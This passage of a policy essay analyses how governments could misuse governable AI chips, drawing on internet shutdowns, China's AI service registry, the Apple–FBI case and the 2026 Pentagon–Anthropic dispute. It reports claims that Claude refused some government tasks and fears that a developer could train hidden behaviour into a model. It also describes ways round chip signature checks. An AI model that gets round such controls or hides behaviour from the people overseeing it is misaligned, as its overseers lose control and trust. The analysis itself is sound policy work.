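Prime Minister Justin Trudeau justified the emergency by citing threats to Canada's security, especially the border blockades, Global News reports. The government could argue for acting quickly because the occupation had lasted weeks and the blockades interrupted trade. The Canadian Civil Liberties Association replied that police could have removed the blockades under existing laws, according to National Magazine.

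The courts sided with the civil liberties groups. In January 2024, Justice Richard Mosley of the Federal Court ruled that the emergency did not meet the Act's requirements. JURIST (2024) reports that Mosley treated freezing an account as a seizure and found the measures unreasonable under Canada's Charter of Rights and Freedoms. The government appealed, and the Federal Court of Appeal ruled against it in January 2026. In its summary of the ruling, *2026 FCA 6* (2026), the court accepted that the economic order had a pressing and substantial objective but called its implementation "ad hoc and fraught with confusion". Banks had to disclose property they had "reason to believe" belonged to a targeted person, without a warrant or specific procedures. The court also found that the government had not shown that existing laws were inadequate.

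Canada's safeguards worked in the sense that the measures were public and brief, and judges independent of the government ruled against them. But the first ruling came 23 months after the freeze, and the appeal ruling came almost four years after it. A ruling that late would be of little use to Northfield, the company in the earlier example, which had four months to save its business.

### Whether cut-offs achieve their aims

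Egypt's shutdown failed to end the protests. Iran's government survived its January protests, and the blackout may have helped, but security forces also killed thousands of people and detained tens of thousands, so it is hard to isolate the blackout's effect. Canada's government ended the protests within days of declaring the emergency, but it had also given police new powers to clear the streets. These included the power to compel tow-truck companies to help (Unpublished, *Federal Court of Appeal decision on use of Emergencies Act expected Friday*, 2026).

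Governments may also use blackouts to hide violence, again with limited success. During a five-day blackout in Tanzania in 2025, people recorded police attacks on protesters and sent the recordings out in small batches. An activist told Rosson and Anthonio that these became important evidence once the internet returned. In Iran, people shared satellite connections with their neighbours, which restored access for thousands in a country of about 90 million.

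Pressure on one identifiable target seems to have worked better than blackouts. Roskomnadzor slowed Twitter to get specific posts removed, and could ease the slowdown when Twitter removed them. Some Iranians could get their phone service back by deleting a post or signing a pledge, though others refused. Captured chip governance would probably resemble these cases more than a blackout, because a government could cut off a company's computing and restore it once the company met a demand.

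### Why selective control costs less

A total shutdown hurts the government's own supporters and tax base. Afshin Kolahi, a member of Iran's Chamber of Commerce, estimated that the blackout cost $30 million to $40 million a day, with indirect losses probably twice as large. At that rate, the 88 days of wartime blackout would have caused $2.6 billion to $3.5 billion in direct losses. About 10 million Iranians have jobs that depend on the internet. Filterwatch considers economic losses one reason the government moved to a whitelist in January.

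Selective access also weakens resistance. A merchant with a connection can keep trading, so they have less reason to demand access for everyone else and something to lose by complaining. Filterwatch says officials gave access to professors and some businesses to reduce opposition from their institutions. Chatham House's *Iran’s internet shutdown signals a new stage of digital isolation* (2026) warns that this divide may let the government keep ordinary people offline for longer.

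Slowing traffic can also help a government hide its censorship, because users often cannot tell deliberate throttling from ordinary congestion. Xue and colleagues point out that many tools for detecting censorship look for blocked sites, not slow ones.

The same economics would apply to AI chips. Stopping every governed chip would interrupt services used by banks, hospitals and the government's own ministries, while most of the country would barely notice a slowdown at Northfield alone. Selective control, however, requires equipment and records that a blackout does not. A badly written rule can also hit the wrong company, as happened when Russia accidentally slowed Microsoft.

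### Applying the conditions to AI chips

To cut off selected users, governments needed a small number of operators, a way to tell users apart, and a legal order that the operators obeyed. Egypt's government needed only the operators and the order for its internet blackout, because it made little attempt to distinguish between users.

AI computing already depends on a few chip manufacturers and large cloud companies. Russia's filters show how a government can centralize control even over a more fragmented industry, by placing its own device inside each company's network. A guarantee processor would play a similar role inside a data centre. OBIT's engineers could send traffic around a faulty box, but the secure enclosure is meant to stop a chip owner from bypassing the processor.

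To tell users apart, Russia used website names, Iran used SIM cards and registered devices, and Canada used police lists and banks' customer records. A licence for each chip would easily identify a company that owns its data centre, much as a white SIM card identifies a privileged official. Identifying a customer in a shared data centre would be harder, because the government would still need the cloud provider's records, as Canada needed the banks' records.

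Governed chips would change the third condition most. Egypt needed its internet providers to withdraw their routes, and Canada needed its banks to search for customers and freeze their accounts. Employees at these companies can delay, leak or object. In Iran, the authorities removed Alireza Rafiei, the head of the mobile operator Irancell, and replaced him with a man who had ties to the defence ministry. Rafiei had reportedly resisted the shutdown, although industry insiders told Filterwatch that the dispute was about technical methods. If chips enforced an updatable ruleset, the government would mainly need the engineers who prepare the update and the people who sign it to obey. Data centre staff would have little choice but to accept the update once the old rules or licences expired.

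### Where the comparison weakens

People can rent computing from another country much more easily than they can use a foreign phone network. During Iran's shutdown, some people went to the border near Baneh to connect through Iraqi SIM cards. A resident told Euronews (2026) that agents raided the site, arrested more than 50 people and searched their phones. By contrast, a company can send its work to a foreign data centre without anyone having to travel. Access to foreign computing would make domestic chip control less effective, especially against small users, who need only a few chips.

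Large companies would find it harder to switch to foreign computing. Northfield might need thousands of advanced chips at short notice, and its customers might have contracts or legal duties that keep their data inside the country. A government could also ban foreign computing, or block the connections and payments needed to use it, perhaps with measures like Russia's filters and Canada's bank order. But each additional measure would be more visible and affect more people.

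Network shutdowns also do harm faster than chip controls would. Protesters who lose phone service cannot coordinate that evening, while a party or newspaper that loses an AI service can usually go back to older methods for a while. A shutdown would therefore be more useful to a government facing a crowd in the capital. Chip controls would be better suited to weakening an institution over months, for example by delaying its research or making its products worse than a competitor's.

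Few opposition parties own data centres, so the more likely direct targets are AI companies, universities with their own computing clusters, large media groups and cloud providers. A government could reach a smaller opponent by ordering a cloud provider to close the opponent's account, just as Canada's government ordered banks to freeze accounts. It would need governed chips only if the provider refused, when it could withhold licences for the provider's chips and endanger service to every other customer. Egypt's regulator had similar power over telephone companies, because it could suspend their licences if they kept their networks on.

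## Chip rules in the hands of an authoritarian government

China's government already decides which AI services may reach the public, so it would have a licensing system ready if it wanted to govern chips. It could also order domestic chip designers such as Huawei to install a controller, though it is not publicly known to have done so. By late 2025 the national cybersecurity standards committee was planning security guidelines for AI accelerators, according to Bird & Bird's *China TMT*, but these may be meant only to keep hackers out.

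### China's register of AI services

The rules come from China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which took effect in August 2023. AI output must uphold "core socialist values" and may not call for overturning the socialist system or encourage separatism. The Measures also ban material that many other governments restrict, such as terrorist propaganda.

Providers of any service that could sway public opinion or mobilize people must file it with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China announced registered generative AI service information* explains that providers register an application built on somebody else's filed model with a local office instead. Providers must file their algorithms separately, a requirement that Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026) call "dual filing" in *Cybersecurity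 2026*.

By 31 October 2026, providers had filed 1,245 services and registered 955 applications, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Each product must prominently display its model's name and its filing or registration number. Cui (2025) reported that the register held 64 services at the end of 2023 and 302 a year later. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) gives a total of 748 at the end of 2025, so the register grew by 497 in the first ten months of 2026, more than in all of 2025.

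Filing also covers AI that runs on a user's own device. Zhang (2026) reported in *7款提供手机端侧生成式人工智能服务完成备案* that the regulator listed seven services that run on phones, including Apple Intelligence, in July 2026. EconoTimes' *Apple Intelligence Gains China Registration for Tablets and Laptops* (2026) reports that Apple Intelligence's registration was extended to those devices in November.

In April 2026 the regulator began a campaign against AI abuses, with unfiled models among its first targets. Xinhua's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第一阶段工作* (2026) reports that officials took action against more than 14,000 websites, apps and AI agents in the first phase and removed nine open datasets. Huawei added a filing check to its app store review. In the second phase, officials acted against about 2,400 more sites and apps and removed 5.61 million pieces of content, according to Xinhua's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第二阶段工作*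 (2026). The operators of chatbots including Doubao and Qianwen tightened their screening of training text and restricted the chatbots' output. Services that refused to correct violations faced warnings, fines, removal or closure.

Many of the published cases would be familiar in other countries, such as fake disaster footage, impersonation of public figures and sexual content that could harm children. But officials also punished accounts that used AI to rewrite the characters in *Journey to the West* and other classics. Because these are the regulator's own examples, they are not evidence of how often it uses the same powers against political speech.

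### Chips that run only approved models

The controls in this part and the next two are inferences from the flexHEG designs and China's existing rules. No Chinese agency is known to have proposed them.

A chip could not enforce China's content rules by itself, because it cannot detect whether a paragraph is subversive. Officials would therefore have to judge a model in advance and sign it, and the chip would then check the signature.

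The guarantee processor would compute a fingerprint of a model's weights as they loaded and check that the regulator had signed it. Large models are spread across many chips, so the regulator could sign a list with one fingerprint for each piece. The chip would also have to detect that it was loading a model. Weights are arrays of numbers, like weather measurements or share prices, so a user could feed an unapproved model to an ordinary mathematics program as data. To prevent this, the chip might have to block every program the regulator had not signed. Weather forecasters and engineering firms would then need approval for their software too.

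The signature would work well against altered models, because retraining an approved model to answer forbidden questions would change its fingerprint and the chip would refuse to run it. But ordinary customization also changes the fingerprint. Of 201 models registered in Beijing at one count, developers had made 109 by fine-tuning models already on the register, according to Beijing Daily's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide in Both AI Model Registration Quantity and Industrial*.

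The regulator could sign every new version of a model, but this could be slow. GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026) reports that filing in Beijing takes two months on average, even after officials sped it up. A developer that updated its model monthly would always have versions waiting. The regulator could instead let trusted developers sign their own changes, but then a disobedient employee, or a thief with the developer's key, could approve an altered model.

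Users could also look for wording that gets an approved model to break its rules. The signature would remain valid because the weights would be unchanged. Chinese developers already deal with this problem. Zhipu, for example, runs extra checks on conversations whose purpose reverses over several turns, according to Xinhua.

Small clusters would leave a larger gap. A single consumer graphics card can run a model with several billion weights, which is enough to draft leaflets or summarize banned books. If the rules exempted such hardware, individuals could run what they liked on it. Older, ungoverned chips wouldn't check for a signature in any case. Apple's registration shows that the government can regulate AI on personal devices through the company that sells them, but a student could still download another model at home.

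### Licences tied to an owner's conduct

An operating licence would require much less from the chip, which would only have to check that the licence named that chip, carried the regulator's signature and had not expired. Officials would judge the owner's conduct themselves, using whatever records they liked. They could give a cooperative publisher's data centre a three-month licence and renew a troublesome university's licence one week at a time.

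To use chip rules against its critics, an authoritarian government would need to know who owned each chip. Aarne and Petrie propose a registry of governed chips, with random visits to confirm that the registered owner still has them, so that states can catch each other cheating on a treaty. The same registry would let a government find every chip belonging to a critic.

An owner who had lost a licence could not get around this check by altering a model, since the check would not depend on the model. But the owner could rent computing from a company in good standing or set up a front company. The government could respond by holding providers responsible for their customers, much as it now relies on app stores to check for filings.

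A small exempt cluster could run a newsletter's AI tools, but not a national service. Ungoverned chips would be more useful to a large organization that had stockpiled them. Aarne and Petrie expect that a government census could find most data-centre chips, because a few large companies own them. They also expect that manufacturers could recall some chips and add controllers, but they don't expect complete coverage.

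### Computing confined to supervised sites

Under a location rule, a chip would work only near an approved server. The chip would send a random number to the server, which would sign it and send it back. Nothing travels faster than light, so a reply within a thousandth of a second would prove the server was no more than 150 kilometres away. If no reply came in time, the chip would lock.

Aarne and Petrie regard this kind of region lock as less open to abuse than device licences, because the servers' owner could target a place but not an individual device. This limit protects large companies less, because a company with its own data centre may be the only user at that site. Switching off the nearby server would then stop only that company.

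Relaying the messages from farther away would add delay, so it would not get past the chip's location check. Users could more simply leave the hardware where it was and log in from somewhere else. The government would then need the site's operator to identify its customers and monitor their work. An altered model would run normally at an approved site unless the chip also checked that models were signed.

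Ungoverned chips could run anywhere, as could small clusters if the rule exempted them, but both would be of little use for training a leading model. Aarne and Petrie doubt that anyone will ever be able to train very powerful models across large numbers of home computers. A location rule would therefore restrict the training of large models much more tightly than the private use of small ones.

### The trusted-computing controversy

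Ross Anderson, a security engineer at Cambridge, warned of remote censorship through hardware more than twenty years before flexHEG. *TCPA / Palladium FAQ* (Anderson, 2002) announced a set of questions and answers about "trusted computing", a plan by Microsoft, Intel, IBM and other companies to put a security chip in personal computers. The chip would store a fingerprint of the computer's hardware and software at start-up and release the keys to protected files only if the computer was in an approved state.

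In the 2003 revision of *'Trusted Computing' Frequently Asked Questions*, Anderson argued that "whoever controls the TC infrastructure will acquire a huge amount of power". Digital files would stay under the control of whoever made them or wrote the software, so a court could order a software company to delete a document from other people's computers. Anderson expected censorship to spread in steps, from child abuse images to libel and copyright cases. A dictator's police might eventually erase everything a dissident had written. People could switch the chip off, but they would lose access to their protected files and perhaps their bank accounts.

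David Safford of IBM Research had already replied to the first version in *Clarifying Misinformation on TCPA* (2002). He accused Anderson of presenting speculation as fact and of confusing the chip with Palladium, a separate and more ambitious Microsoft project. According to Safford, the chip only answered requests and could not stop a program from running. Its owner could disable it, and on IBM's machines could unplug it. Its designers wanted to protect the owner's data from outsiders, so they had not tried to protect the chip against physical attack by the owner. Safford conceded that somebody could build a blacklist of software, but said this was possible with or without the chip.

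Safford was right about the hardware of the time. Anderson's 2003 revision describes the chip as a passive monitor, whereas the first version described it as taking control of the computer at start-up. Microsoft later abandoned most of Palladium. The security chips became common, and Windows 11 has required one since 2021, but they did not lead to the general system of document deletion that Anderson feared. Amazon did something similar on a closed device in 2009, when it remotely deleted copies of *Nineteen Eighty-Four* from customers' Kindles after discovering that the seller lacked the rights. It could do this because it controlled the Kindle's software and the customers' accounts.

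Safford's reply would not work for the enforcing form of flexHEG, which could stop a program from running and could not be unplugged by the owner. Anderson's worry about whoever controls the system therefore applies more directly to flexHEG than it did to the 2002 chip.

### The flexHEG designers' defence

Aarne and Petrie propose keeping enforcement off personal devices, which would protect private communication if the government accepted that limit. But a government that makes its own chips can decide which ones count as specialized AI chips. Aarne and Petrie expect states to adjust the thresholds as AI changes, and they note that no mechanism would stop a chip-producing country from departing from an agreed standard.

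They also favour open designs, such as the security chip plans published by the OpenTitan project, so that outside experts can look for back doors. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that a flaw might still escape notice, especially in the physical defences. To catch tampering at the factory, they suggest testing perhaps one finished device in 1,000, which would give a 63% chance of detecting a batch of 1,000 compromised chips.

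These precautions are meant to expose hidden changes, so they would not stop a government that openly installed its own public keys. Its chips could match the published design and still accept only its signatures. An open design would even reduce its engineering work. China would be unlikely to accept foreign keys. It questioned Nvidia about possible back doors in 2025, and in the trusted-computing era it developed its own security module with Chinese encryption algorithms.

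An owner's right to refuse verification is useful only where courts will protect owners who refuse. An authoritarian government could make refusal an offence, and China's regulator already punishes services that refuse to correct violations.

Verification could even leave some owners worse off. A data-centre manager who is asked for a written report today can be vague, or lie to protect a customer. A statement signed by the guarantee processor would be much harder to falsify, so if refusing became too dangerous, the manager would have no quiet way to resist. Aarne and Petrie accept that flexHEG could make reporting requirements somewhat easier to impose.

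They also suggest that states could spread the chip supply chain across countries so that none could make AI chips alone, which would constrain such a government more. As of April 2025, no country had a complete domestic supply chain for the most advanced AI chips. But a government can put new firmware on chips it has already bought, and China is trying to depend less on foreign suppliers.

### How much power the chips would add

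There is a good case that governed chips would add little to the government's existing control. China's register already covers the services that most people use, and their providers generally comply. The government can close a company, arrest its managers or cut off its network connection, as other governments have done. Chip rules would probably miss a dissident running a small model at home, and the police can easily find a large data centre without them. Mandatory rules could also harm the government, since a faulty update or a stolen policy key could stop computing that its own ministries and army needed.

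The opposite argument is that chip rules would cover what the register misses. The filing duty applies only to services for the public, so a research group can run an unfiled model for its own staff. A chip that required signed models would extend control to that private use. It would also block unapproved models before they ran, whereas officials in the 2026 campaign had to find thousands of products that were already available.

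Governed chips would also shift power from local officials to the central government. Each region now carries out the campaign in its own way. Xinhua describes officials in Zhejiang giving companies tailored advice on compliance and officials in Guangdong pressing app makers one by one to fix violations. A local office may also go easy on an important employer. If the central regulator held the policy keys, it could withhold a licence without the local office's help.

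The second case is stronger for universities, research groups and medium-sized companies with their own clusters. It is weak for individuals, who need little hardware, and for the largest providers, which the government already supervises closely.

Even so, an authoritarian government might not need flexHEG to get most of this power. The secure enclosure is designed to withstand owners as capable as foreign states, but a domestic company that opened its chips would also have to fear the police. Simple licensing firmware, backed by inspections and prison sentences, might be enough in ordinary times. The sturdier hardware would matter more in a political crisis. Inspectors and local police might stop carrying out orders, but chips that needed a new licence every week would still stop working without one.

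## Apple, Anthropic and the US government's power over firms

An American company that resists the government can usually go to court. Two disputes show how much protection that gives. In 2016 the FBI tried to make Apple sign software that would weaken the security of one of its phones. In 2026 the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic, an AI developer that had refused to drop two limits on military use of its models.

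Each dispute resembles one way of holding the policy keys, although neither involved governed chips. If a chip manufacturer held the keys, the government would need the manufacturer's signature, as the FBI needed Apple's. A government that held the keys itself could act first and leave the company to sue, as the Pentagon did with Anthropic.

### The FBI's demand for a signature

In December 2015 a married couple killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California, and died in a shootout with police. The FBI recovered an iPhone 5C that one of them had used for work. The FBI had a warrant to search the phone, and the county department that owned it consented, but nobody knew the passcode. The phone imposed growing delays after wrong guesses, required each guess to be entered by hand, and might erase its data after the tenth wrong guess.

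The FBI wanted a version of the iPhone's operating system without these limits, so that a computer could try every code. The phone took about 80 milliseconds to check each guess, so trying all 10,000 four-digit codes would take less than 14 minutes. FBI engineers might have been able to write this software themselves, but an iPhone only runs an operating system signed with Apple's private key, which only Apple had.

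On 16 February 2016, magistrate judge Sheri Pym ordered Apple to write and sign the software. She relied on the All Writs Act of 1789, which lets federal courts issue orders "necessary or appropriate" to their work. The software would contain the phone's unique identifier and run only on that phone. Changing the identifier would invalidate the signature. Apple could also keep the phone and the software on its premises while the FBI sent passcode guesses remotely.

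The government's main precedent was a 1977 Supreme Court ruling, *United States v. New York Telephone Co.*, which allowed a judge to make a telephone company help record the numbers a suspect dialled. The court had considered how closely the company was connected to the matter, how heavy the burden was and whether investigators needed the help. Prosecutors argued that Apple was closely connected because it had chosen to control what software its phones would run. They said the work was small for so large a company and that nobody else could do it. Their request concerned one phone, followed a mass killing and had the owner's consent. By the government's count, Apple had helped extract data from at least 70 iPhones under earlier court orders.

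Apple had already given the FBI the data it held on its own servers. It estimated that the new software would take six to ten employees two to four weeks to write, but it worried more about later orders. Manhattan's district attorney alone had 175 Apple devices to unlock. Apple argued that if a judge could make it remove one protection, another could make it switch on a customer's microphone. It also said that forcing it to write and sign code was compelled speech. The government replied that the code was functional and that nobody outside Apple would see it.

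In a footnote to a filing in March, the Justice Department said Apple could instead hand over its source code and signing key and let the government write the software itself. The department said it had not asked for them because it thought Apple would like that even less. An order for one signature produces only one piece of signed software, whereas the key would have let the FBI sign software for any iPhone without going back to Apple. A government that obtained a chip manufacturer's policy key would have the same freedom until somebody replaced the matching public key in every chip.

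### The ruling in New York and the end of the case

On 29 February 2016, magistrate judge James Orenstein in Brooklyn refused a similar request in a drug case, even though the burden on Apple was lighter than in California. The phone ran an older operating system, which Apple could get past without writing new software. Orenstein, whose ruling did not bind Pym, reasoned that Congress had considered making companies like Apple give this kind of help and had not done so, and that prosecutors could not use a law from 1789 to get it from a judge instead.

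No higher court chose between them. On 21 March, the day before Pym's hearing, the government asked for a delay because an outside party had offered a way into the phone. A week later it announced that it had the data and dropped the case. It also dropped the Brooklyn case in April, after someone supplied the passcode. The Justice Department's inspector general found in 2018 that poor communication between FBI technical units had delayed the search for outside help.

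The California dispute lasted 41 days, and Apple never signed the software the FBI wanted. Delay favoured Apple because the FBI could not change the phone's software while the company's lawyers argued. American courts have not settled whether the All Writs Act lets them compel a company to sign software. A chip manufacturer could therefore contest an order to sign a policy update, but one that needs government permission to export its products, as Nvidia does, might prefer to cooperate.

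### Britain's secret order

Apple and the FBI argued in public, and other technology companies filed briefs on Apple's side. Britain's Investigatory Powers Act of 2016 allows a much more secretive procedure. With a judicial commissioner's approval, the home secretary can serve a company with a technical capability notice, which requires it to maintain a means of giving the authorities data. The company must not reveal that the notice exists.

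Apple received such a notice in January 2025, and the *Washington Post* revealed it the next month. The order reportedly covered users worldwide, including those who had turned on Advanced Data Protection, an optional setting that encrypts cloud backups with keys Apple doesn't hold. Apple could not have complied without changing its software, and it instead stopped offering the setting in Britain.

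British ministers would not confirm the order. They defended the law by saying that police need access to investigate terrorism and child abuse, and that a notice only preserves the ability to access data, so officials still need a separate warrant to read a particular person's data. Apple challenged the order before the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which ruled in April 2025 that the government could not keep the case's existence secret.

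In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, the US director of national intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to withdraw the demand. In October newspapers reported that the Home Office had issued a second order, limited to British users. At the end of 2025 new customers in Britain still could not turn on the setting, and no court had publicly ruled whether either order was lawful.

Diplomatic pressure seems to have narrowed the order more than litigation did. The pressure came from a foreign government that wanted to protect its own citizens, and a developer in a dispute with its own government would rarely have such an ally. Secrecy would also be a greater problem for chips. If a government secretly ordered a manufacturer to sign an update, data-centre owners would receive a validly signed file and could not tell that the manufacturer had signed it under compulsion.

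### The Pentagon's ultimatum to Anthropic

The Anthropic dispute began as a contract negotiation. Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California set out the undisputed facts in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. The terms of use prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks targets without human involvement.

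That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept those two. On 24 February 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would name it a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. The second threat was closer to the FBI's demand, because the government would have compelled the company to work for it.

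Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, President Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for some. About an hour later, Hegseth announced he was directing the Pentagon to designate the company. He also said that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do any business with Anthropic, even on unrelated work.

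The formal designations, dated 3 March, rested on two laws:

| Law | Whom the risk must come from | Kind of conduct | Court that heard the challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 U.S.C. § 3252, from a 2010 defence law | "an adversary" | Sabotaging or otherwise subverting a national security system | Federal district court in California |
| 41 U.S.C. § 4713, from a 2018 procurement law | "any person" | Sabotaging or otherwise manipulating information technology to disrupt or control its use | D.C. Circuit, an appeals court in Washington |

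Both laws require the secretary to find in writing that the exclusion is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available.

On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer told staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days and extended the ban to contractors' military work. More than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they were worried about working with it. The company estimated that the full set of measures would cost it between half and all of its defence-related revenue, and several billion dollars of its total revenue for 2026. It could still train models and serve other customers because the government had targeted its sales but not its access to computing power.

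### The arguments on each side

The government's central argument was that operational control of the military belongs to the president and the Pentagon, "not a tech company", as Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche said in comments reported by MeriTalk. The government argued that soldiers could die if Claude declined a task during combat because of Anthropic's values. Under Secretary Emil Michael, who negotiated with Anthropic, said its leaders had proposed that officials call the company in real time when they wanted an exception to one of the two limits. He also said an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Claude had refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in 2025.

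Another argument was technical. Nobody can fully inspect what a large AI model has learned, so a supplier could train a hidden behaviour into a later version that tests might miss. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation* quotes government lawyer Eric Hamilton describing the fear that Anthropic, instead of merely objecting, "will manipulate the software". The government said ordinary contract powers would not deal adequately with the use of Claude in subcontractors' work. It also denied punishing speech. Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without penalty, the designation came only after it refused the contract term, and the Pentagon had kept negotiating after the company went public.

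Anthropic replied that it could not see, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon had installed it. The Pentagon and its cloud providers tested every new version before use. Officials had given the company a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, while the same two limits were in force. The CDC had been using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic had worked to fix the problem. Amodei had told the Pentagon that the company did not object to the military operation, and he had repeatedly offered to help it switch suppliers. In the Washington case, Anthropic also pointed out that the Pentagon was demanding up to six more months of service from a supposedly dangerous supplier, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

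By the summer the government had stopped arguing that Anthropic could disable Claude during an operation. A military could still reasonably worry that a supplier might disable its equipment, and that worry would apply much more to a chip with an expiring licence than it did to Claude.

### The California ruling

Anthropic sued in both courts on 9 March. On 26 March Lin issued a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that stopped the government from carrying out the president's directive, Hegseth's announcement and the designation under the 2010 law. The government complied with the order and appealed, but did not ask for an emergency stay.

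In the final ruling, on 27 August, Lin found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. To win, the company had to show that its public criticism was a substantial motive for the punishment. The government could still have won by proving that it would have done the same thing without the criticism. Much of the evidence against the government came from its own officials. Hegseth's announcement accused Anthropic of "arrogance", and Michael's four-page risk memo complained of its "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The day after the designation, Michael wrote to Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal, which Lin found hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage.

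She also ruled that Anthropic should have had notice and a chance to respond before the government acted. She read the 2010 law as aimed at covert sabotage, so an openly stated contract term did not make the company an "adversary" under it. The government conceded that no statute supported Hegseth's ban on contractors doing business with Anthropic, though it had declined to accept an injunction against the ban.

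The Pentagon's internal safeguards had failed before the case reached a judge. Its regulations called for the under secretary for intelligence to write a risk assessment. Michael wrote it instead, while he was negotiating with the company, and finished it one business day after Hegseth announced the result. The letters to Congress were supposed to discuss less intrusive measures but did not. Lin noted that Congress had not asked for more information.

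Anthropic won only part of its case. Lin rejected its claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers and ruled for several agencies that had taken no final action. She also left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude by lawful means.

### The ruling in Washington

The D.C. Circuit saw the dispute differently, and on 8 April it refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 law. It weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing military procurement during a war (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse). *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports that judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao questioned at the May hearing whether the court could second-guess Hegseth at all. The Pentagon reconsidered the designation and reaffirmed it on 3 June, so Anthropic filed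 a second petition (Foretek, *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation*, 2026).

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit ruled for the Pentagon by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Anthropic admitted that it trained restrictions into Claude, and these had more than once stopped the model from performing government tasks. The argument over the overseas operation had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would work when needed. Katsas wrote in the majority opinion that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

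The majority found no violation of free speech. In its view, the Pentagon acted because Anthropic had refused an essential contract term, not because the company supported regulating AI. The majority also found that prompt notice, followed by a fair chance to contest the exclusion, was enough. The 2018 law lets the secretary delay notice for urgent national security reasons.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She did not think the law treated "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as the kind of risk that justified a blacklist, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

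The courts disagreed partly because the laws differed. An American supplier fits more easily under "any person" than under "an adversary", and the D.C. Circuit did not have to defend the president's government-wide ban or Hegseth's boycott. But the courts also read the government's motive differently. Lin thought the government had punished public criticism, while Katsas thought it had responded to a refusal in a negotiation. I think the disagreement over motive would matter more for a company like Northfield, because officials who want to punish a company can often find a real commercial or technical dispute to cite.

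On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it had in mind. The petition was still pending on 20 November. That day, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) predicted that the full court would probably take the case, citing three major cases since 2018 in which it had reversed rulings for the executive.

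For now, the Pentagon can remove Claude from its systems and keep it out of contractors' military work. The California ruling still protects Anthropic's business with other agencies and contractors' use of Claude outside military work.

### Days in court and minutes on a chip

| Event in 2026 | Date | Days after the 27 February announcements |
|---|---|---|
| First agencies block Claude | 27 February | 0 |
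| Anthropic sues | 9 March | 10 |
| California court issues a temporary injunction | 26 March | 27 |
| D.C. Circuit refuses a stay | 8 April | 40 |
| California court rules for Anthropic | 27 August | 181 |
| D.C. Circuit rules for the Pentagon | 25 September | 210 |

These courts moved faster than Canada's, which took 23 months to first rule on the frozen bank accounts. Lin stopped most of the measures against Anthropic 17 days after it sued. If Northfield got an injunction that fast, it would still have most of its four months left. But the final rulings took six and seven months, and a company denied temporary relief, as Anthropic was in Washington, would have to survive until the final ruling.

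The government's slowness also helped Anthropic. The General Services Administration and the Office of Personnel Management cut off Claude on the first day, but the Treasury took about a week, and the health department was still asking staff to identify alternatives on 2 March. The Pentagon gave itself 180 days. A chip could apply a new rule within minutes of receiving it, and a ten-minute licence would expire long before a court order like Lin's injunction, which took 27 days.

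### Legal checks on a policy update

The ban on retaliation would apply to a policy update, but Northfield would have less evidence of a retaliatory motive than Anthropic had. Hegseth and Trump announced their motive on social media, whereas version 41 came with a safety rationale. The D.C. Circuit's ruling suggests that some judges would accept a plausible security reason even after a public quarrel.

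Northfield's right to a hearing would depend on the form of the abuse. The Supreme Court held in 1915, in *Bi-Metallic Investment Co. v. State Board of Equalization*, that people affected by a general rule have no constitutional right to be heard individually. Version 41 was written as a general rule. Federal agencies must normally publish a proposed rule and take comments before adopting it, but they can skip these steps for good cause, and the agency would cite the recent accident.

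A refused licence would be easier to challenge. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, a company that applies for renewal on time generally keeps its existing licence until the agency makes a final decision. If this applied to operating licences, Northfield could still be legally entitled to compute after its chips stopped working. The law would protect Northfield in practice only if the agency had to sign temporary extensions.

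Courts would face a similar difficulty in undoing an unlawful update. Lin could help Anthropic by ordering officials to stop enforcing their ban. But if a judge struck down version 41, rollback protection would prevent Northfield's chips from returning to version 40. Waiting for version 41 to expire would not restore the old rules either. The agency would have to put the old rules into a version 42 and sign it.

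The judge would then be ordering a government official to sign, as Pym tried to make Apple do in 2016. The president might be able to dismiss the official for obeying, and the judge could fine or even jail the official for contempt for refusing. Northfield's chips would stay slow until somebody with the key signed.

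## Chip vendors that hold the keys

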